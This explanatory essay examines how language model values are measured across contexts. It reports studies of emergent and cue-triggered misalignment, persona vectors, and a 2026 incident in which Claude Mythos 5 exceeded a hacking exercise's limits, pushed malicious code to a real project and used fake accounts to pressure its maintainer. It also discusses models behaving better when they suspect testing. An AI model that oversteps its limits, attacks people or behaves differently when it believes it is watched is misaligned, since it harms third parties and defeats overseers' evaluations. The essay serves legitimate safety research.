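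*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models avoid endorsing less admired values such as hedonism when asked directly, but express them in response to indirect prompts. This could reflect something closer to concealment, or the two kinds of prompt may call up different sorts of text. Demonstrating concealment would require evidence that a model's answers change with who will apparently read them, while its choices stay the same.

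## What a language model says in one context and what its weights encode

A language model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. Once training stops, the weights fix how likely the model is to give each possible response to any text it receives. That text, the *context*, includes the company's instructions, the conversation so far, any notes kept from earlier work and the latest question. A model's *disposition* is the whole mapping from contexts to responses, and an *expression* is one response in one context.

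A model's output can vary even when the weights and the context stay the same, because responses involve chance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a simulated hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs. The model's disposition in that exercise is a rate of roughly one in five, which cannot be seen in a single run.

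### Three explanations for the same result

Suppose a model agrees with a statement 10% of the time in one survey and 40% of the time in a later one. Between the surveys, the company began opening every conversation with an instruction to be frank, and it may also have retrained the model. The table gives invented rates for three possible histories. The surveys measured only the first and last columns.

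| What happened | Before, no instruction | Before, with instruction | After, no instruction | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction was new but the weights were the same | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| Retraining changed behaviour only with the instruction | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Retraining changed behaviour broadly | 10% | 10% | 40% | 40% |

Every row gives the same survey result. To find out which history is true, researchers need the middle columns, and they can fill them in if they still have a copy of the old model. The change then splits into two parts:

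total change = (old weights with instruction − old weights without) + (new weights with instruction − old weights with instruction)

The first bracket is the effect of the context, and the second is the effect of retraining in the new context. In the top row they are 30 and 0 points, and in the other two rows they are 0 and 30. Only the third column distinguishes conditional retraining from broad retraining. Both kinds of retraining change the disposition, but after conditional retraining, a survey given without the instruction will show no difference.

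### The same weights in different situations

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, setting each question in 625 situations that varied in economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. They converted the answers into scores on ten basic values. Changing the social norms in the description significantly shifted eight of the ten scores, and changing the hierarchy shifted six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most, while concern for other people hardly moved.

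Zhang and colleagues attribute the values a model expresses to its weights, its context and its reasoning. When models reasoned in writing before they answered, their overall sensitivity to the situation fell 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39 on the study's measure (the paper gives 8%), but their sensitivity to risk rose 13%. Reasoning is less distinct as a source than the other two, because the weights produce it and it then becomes part of the context for the final answer.

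If this division is useful, it should predict which values a new prompt can shift and which require something more, such as retraining. Zhang and colleagues made 20 such predictions, for ten values in each of two small models, and 14 held up on a separate set of data. But a prompt alone was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so predicting that every time would have been more accurate. Of the eight values they expected to need more than a prompt, only two matched the prediction. For these two models at least, a large shift in a questionnaire score could easily come from the context alone.

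### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces worse behaviour in many other contexts. One explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that training induces general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one task.

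Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured how much the effect varies. They retrained eight models on each of 13 data sets and tested them before and after on eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice would be expected to give more of it. For each behaviour, they calculated

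shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 20% of answers before retraining and 60% after, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. The average shift ranged from 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B. Versions retrained on good answers to the same prompts hardly shifted, so the content of the bad answers caused the change.

Neither extreme result is entirely reliable. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Qwen's network has an unusual design, and the retraining method adjusted only part of it, which could explain why so little changed.

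Most earlier studies used eight standard questions and reported one overall rate of misaligned answers. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of retrained models with identical rates on those questions, but in 68% of the pairs the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Models retrained on insecure code, the original example, averaged zero on the standard questions even though their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. A single score can therefore fail to show a change in disposition, much as the average of a value index can when its parts move in opposite directions.

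*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is. Narrow training also produced misalignment in its experiments, but the results depended heavily on minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment permanently, largely because of how long the example responses were. When the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again. Retraining can clearly change behaviour far outside the subject of the training data, but the change may be shallow and temporary.

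### Changes that appear only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues retrained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers formatted like code, the rate was 25%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers with the same formatting. These measured rates follow the pattern in the second row of the invented table.

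The cue can be something few testers would think of. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The retrained model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip.

Mixing good and bad examples might teach a model to keep the two apart. To test whether that contrast is necessary, Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models only on harmful medical advice, always accompanied by a particular formatting request. With the request, 12.2% to 22.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.0% to 1.0% without it. The models therefore learned the separation without any good examples. Rewording the request roughly halved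 the rate in one model, so a tester who used similar wording might still notice the misalignment. The separation was weaker for financial advice, where 6% to 16% of answers were misaligned without the request.

Further training on good behaviour reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 helpful examples, Dubiński and colleagues' model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. A model that could recognise training might also strategically give the responses that training rewards and behave differently elsewhere.

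These models resemble people who follow one norm at work and another at home. A model's answers with and without the cue are both part of its disposition, and nothing in these experiments suggests that the answers with the cue are its real ones and the others a pretence. In that respect, the models differ from a person who conceals a private view at work.

### Character traits inside the network

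Questioning a model can cover only some contexts, so researchers also look inside it. As a model processes text, its network computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers use them to find a *persona vector*, a direction in the activations that corresponds to a character trait. They prompt the model to write some responses that show the trait and some that do not, then subtract one average from the other:

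persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Suppose a network has only two activations, which average 3 and 1 in flattering responses and 1 and 2 in other responses. The vector for flattery is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). Adding it to the activations while the model writes should make the response more flattering, and subtracting it should make it less so. Researchers can also measure how far the activations point in that direction, without asking the model about itself.

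Persona vectors help explain emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that these vectors predicted the personality changes that narrow training produced, and that adding or subtracting them could induce or suppress misalignment. They also seem to form early. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors taken from early in pretraining, when the model was only learning to predict text, could still steer the finished model.

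Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied the method to 53 traits in two models. They scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. They classed a trait as a default if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained little from it, as latent if it started below 70 and gained at least 10 points, and as resistant otherwise.

| Model | Default traits | Latent traits | Resistant traits |
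|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 6 |

The defaults included empathy and all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, while steering most affected exaggeration, invented facts and sycophancy. The scores are approximate, partly because gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models studied, also did the scoring.

Finding a latent trait does not show that a model will ever express it. Steering changes the network's activations, whereas a disposition, as defined here, is what the unaltered network does with any text. A model might become sycophantic when researchers steer it but never in response to a prompt. Persona vectors are therefore better evidence of disposition when researchers use them to monitor an unaltered model than when they use them to steer it.

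### An attack the model called harmful

In the most serious of the July 2026 runs, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as a simulated part of the exercise. In October, the institute published an investigation into whether the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

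During long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has done so far. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

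With about four added statements, the model said more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and break the rules. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Only a direct order in the summary not to attack reduced the attacks much, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they called the attack harmful. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

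One explanation is that the question brings up a consideration that the task does not, as Zaller and Feldman's theory of survey answers would predict for people. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour an account closer to motivated reasoning. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the faulty arguments they identified all supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 produced more such arguments than less capable Anthropic models. The two explanations are compatible, since a model pursuing a task may either ignore possible harm or argue it away.

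Anthropic's analyses of Mythos 5's internals gave some evidence that when the model takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, it represents them as transgressive. If so, the model has the relevant information during a task, but the information affects its answers more than its actions.

These results show that asking a model about an action can be a poor way to predict whether it will take it, even when the question and the task share the same background information. They are not evidence of preference falsification, because the researchers changed the facts about the target, not who would apparently read the answer.

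### Suspected testing as an audience

A sign that it is being tested is the closest thing a language model has to an audience judging its answers. Such a sign could change the model's answers even if the model fears nothing, because training may have made it respond differently to text that looks like a test.

The institute also ran 100 simulated hacking scenarios and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often that their behaviour was being tested. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or this suspicion explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

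Let *s* be the share of runs in which a model suspects a test, *a* its attack rate when it does, and *u* its attack rate when it does not. Then

attack rate in the test = s × a + (1 − s) × u

Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 20% of the time otherwise. If the share of test runs in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 90%, the measured attack rate falls from 19.6% to 2%. In ordinary use, where little suggests a test, the rate could still be 20%. Changing sensitivity bias can create a false trend in surveys in the same way.

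*s* is difficult to measure. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in its reasoning in 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified one. The 2% figure misses unspoken suspicion, which Anthropic says is common. The 45% figure may be too high, because asking about the purpose of an exercise suggests that it has a hidden one. Researchers can instead weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and see what changes. When Anthropic did this with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the model's behaviour became slightly worse.

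Suspecting that its surroundings are fake can also make a model more likely to attack, because it expects nobody to get hurt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated. Its attack rate in a real system could be lower if it took the fabrication as permission, or higher if it took it as a warning. Researchers therefore need to know what kind of test the model suspects, just as pollsters need to know which answer a respondent thinks the interviewer prefers.

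### Whether there is one value to find

Researchers can ask identical copies of a language model the same question before different apparent audiences, which they cannot do with people. If they asked each of two versions of a model 10,000 times in each of two contexts, the standard error of the change in the audience's effect from one version to the other would be at most 1 percentage point, compared with about 8.5 points for the human example with two list experiments of 1,000 people each. Researchers cannot test every context, and it remains uncertain which ones they should choose. Even a set of 625 situations might leave out a relevant one, such as a fishing trip.

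Zhang and colleagues think all this precision could reveal a single underlying value, but this is disputed. They find that each model's answers vary around a stable centre, and that 11 of 21 models vary less than the population of any country. This comparison is uneven because a country's variation comes from differences between people, while a model's comes from one model answering many times. One person's repeated answers would also vary less than a nation's. Any set of answers also has an average, whether or not something inside the model corresponds to it, and that average depends on the mix of contexts. With the rates of 10% and 40% in the invented example, the average is 25% if half the contexts contain the instruction, but 13% if only a tenth do.

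Persona vectors are stronger evidence for this view. *Where is the Mind?* argues that a single direction in the activations can affect behaviour in almost all contexts, roughly as one would expect an underlying value to. Emergent misalignment also supports this view, since training a model on one bad habit would be unlikely to change so many others if they had nothing in common.

The opposing view is that a model has many behaviours tied to particular contexts, and that "its values" is only a summary of them. Dubiński and colleagues say their retrained models have completely different personas depending on seemingly insignificant cues. In Domingues and colleagues' study, models with the same overall score often misbehaved in different ways, and *An Emergent Mirage* finds little evidence of a stable internal signature of misalignment. Zeng and colleagues cite a proof that steering vectors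 are not uniquely identifiable, so more than one vector may work, and steering a model successfully does not establish that researchers have found the value that normally guides it.

Some researchers doubt that people have fixed attitudes either, but the question is easier to test with models. If a model has a general value, measuring it in some contexts should predict what the model does in others. Freedman and Toni's formula for models' choices passed a limited version of this test, on new problems of the same kind. Answers to direct questions about harm failed a harder version, because they did not predict what Mythos 5 did in the middle of a task. So far, the evidence supports traits that influence behavior in many contexts, but not a single value that governs behavior in all of them.
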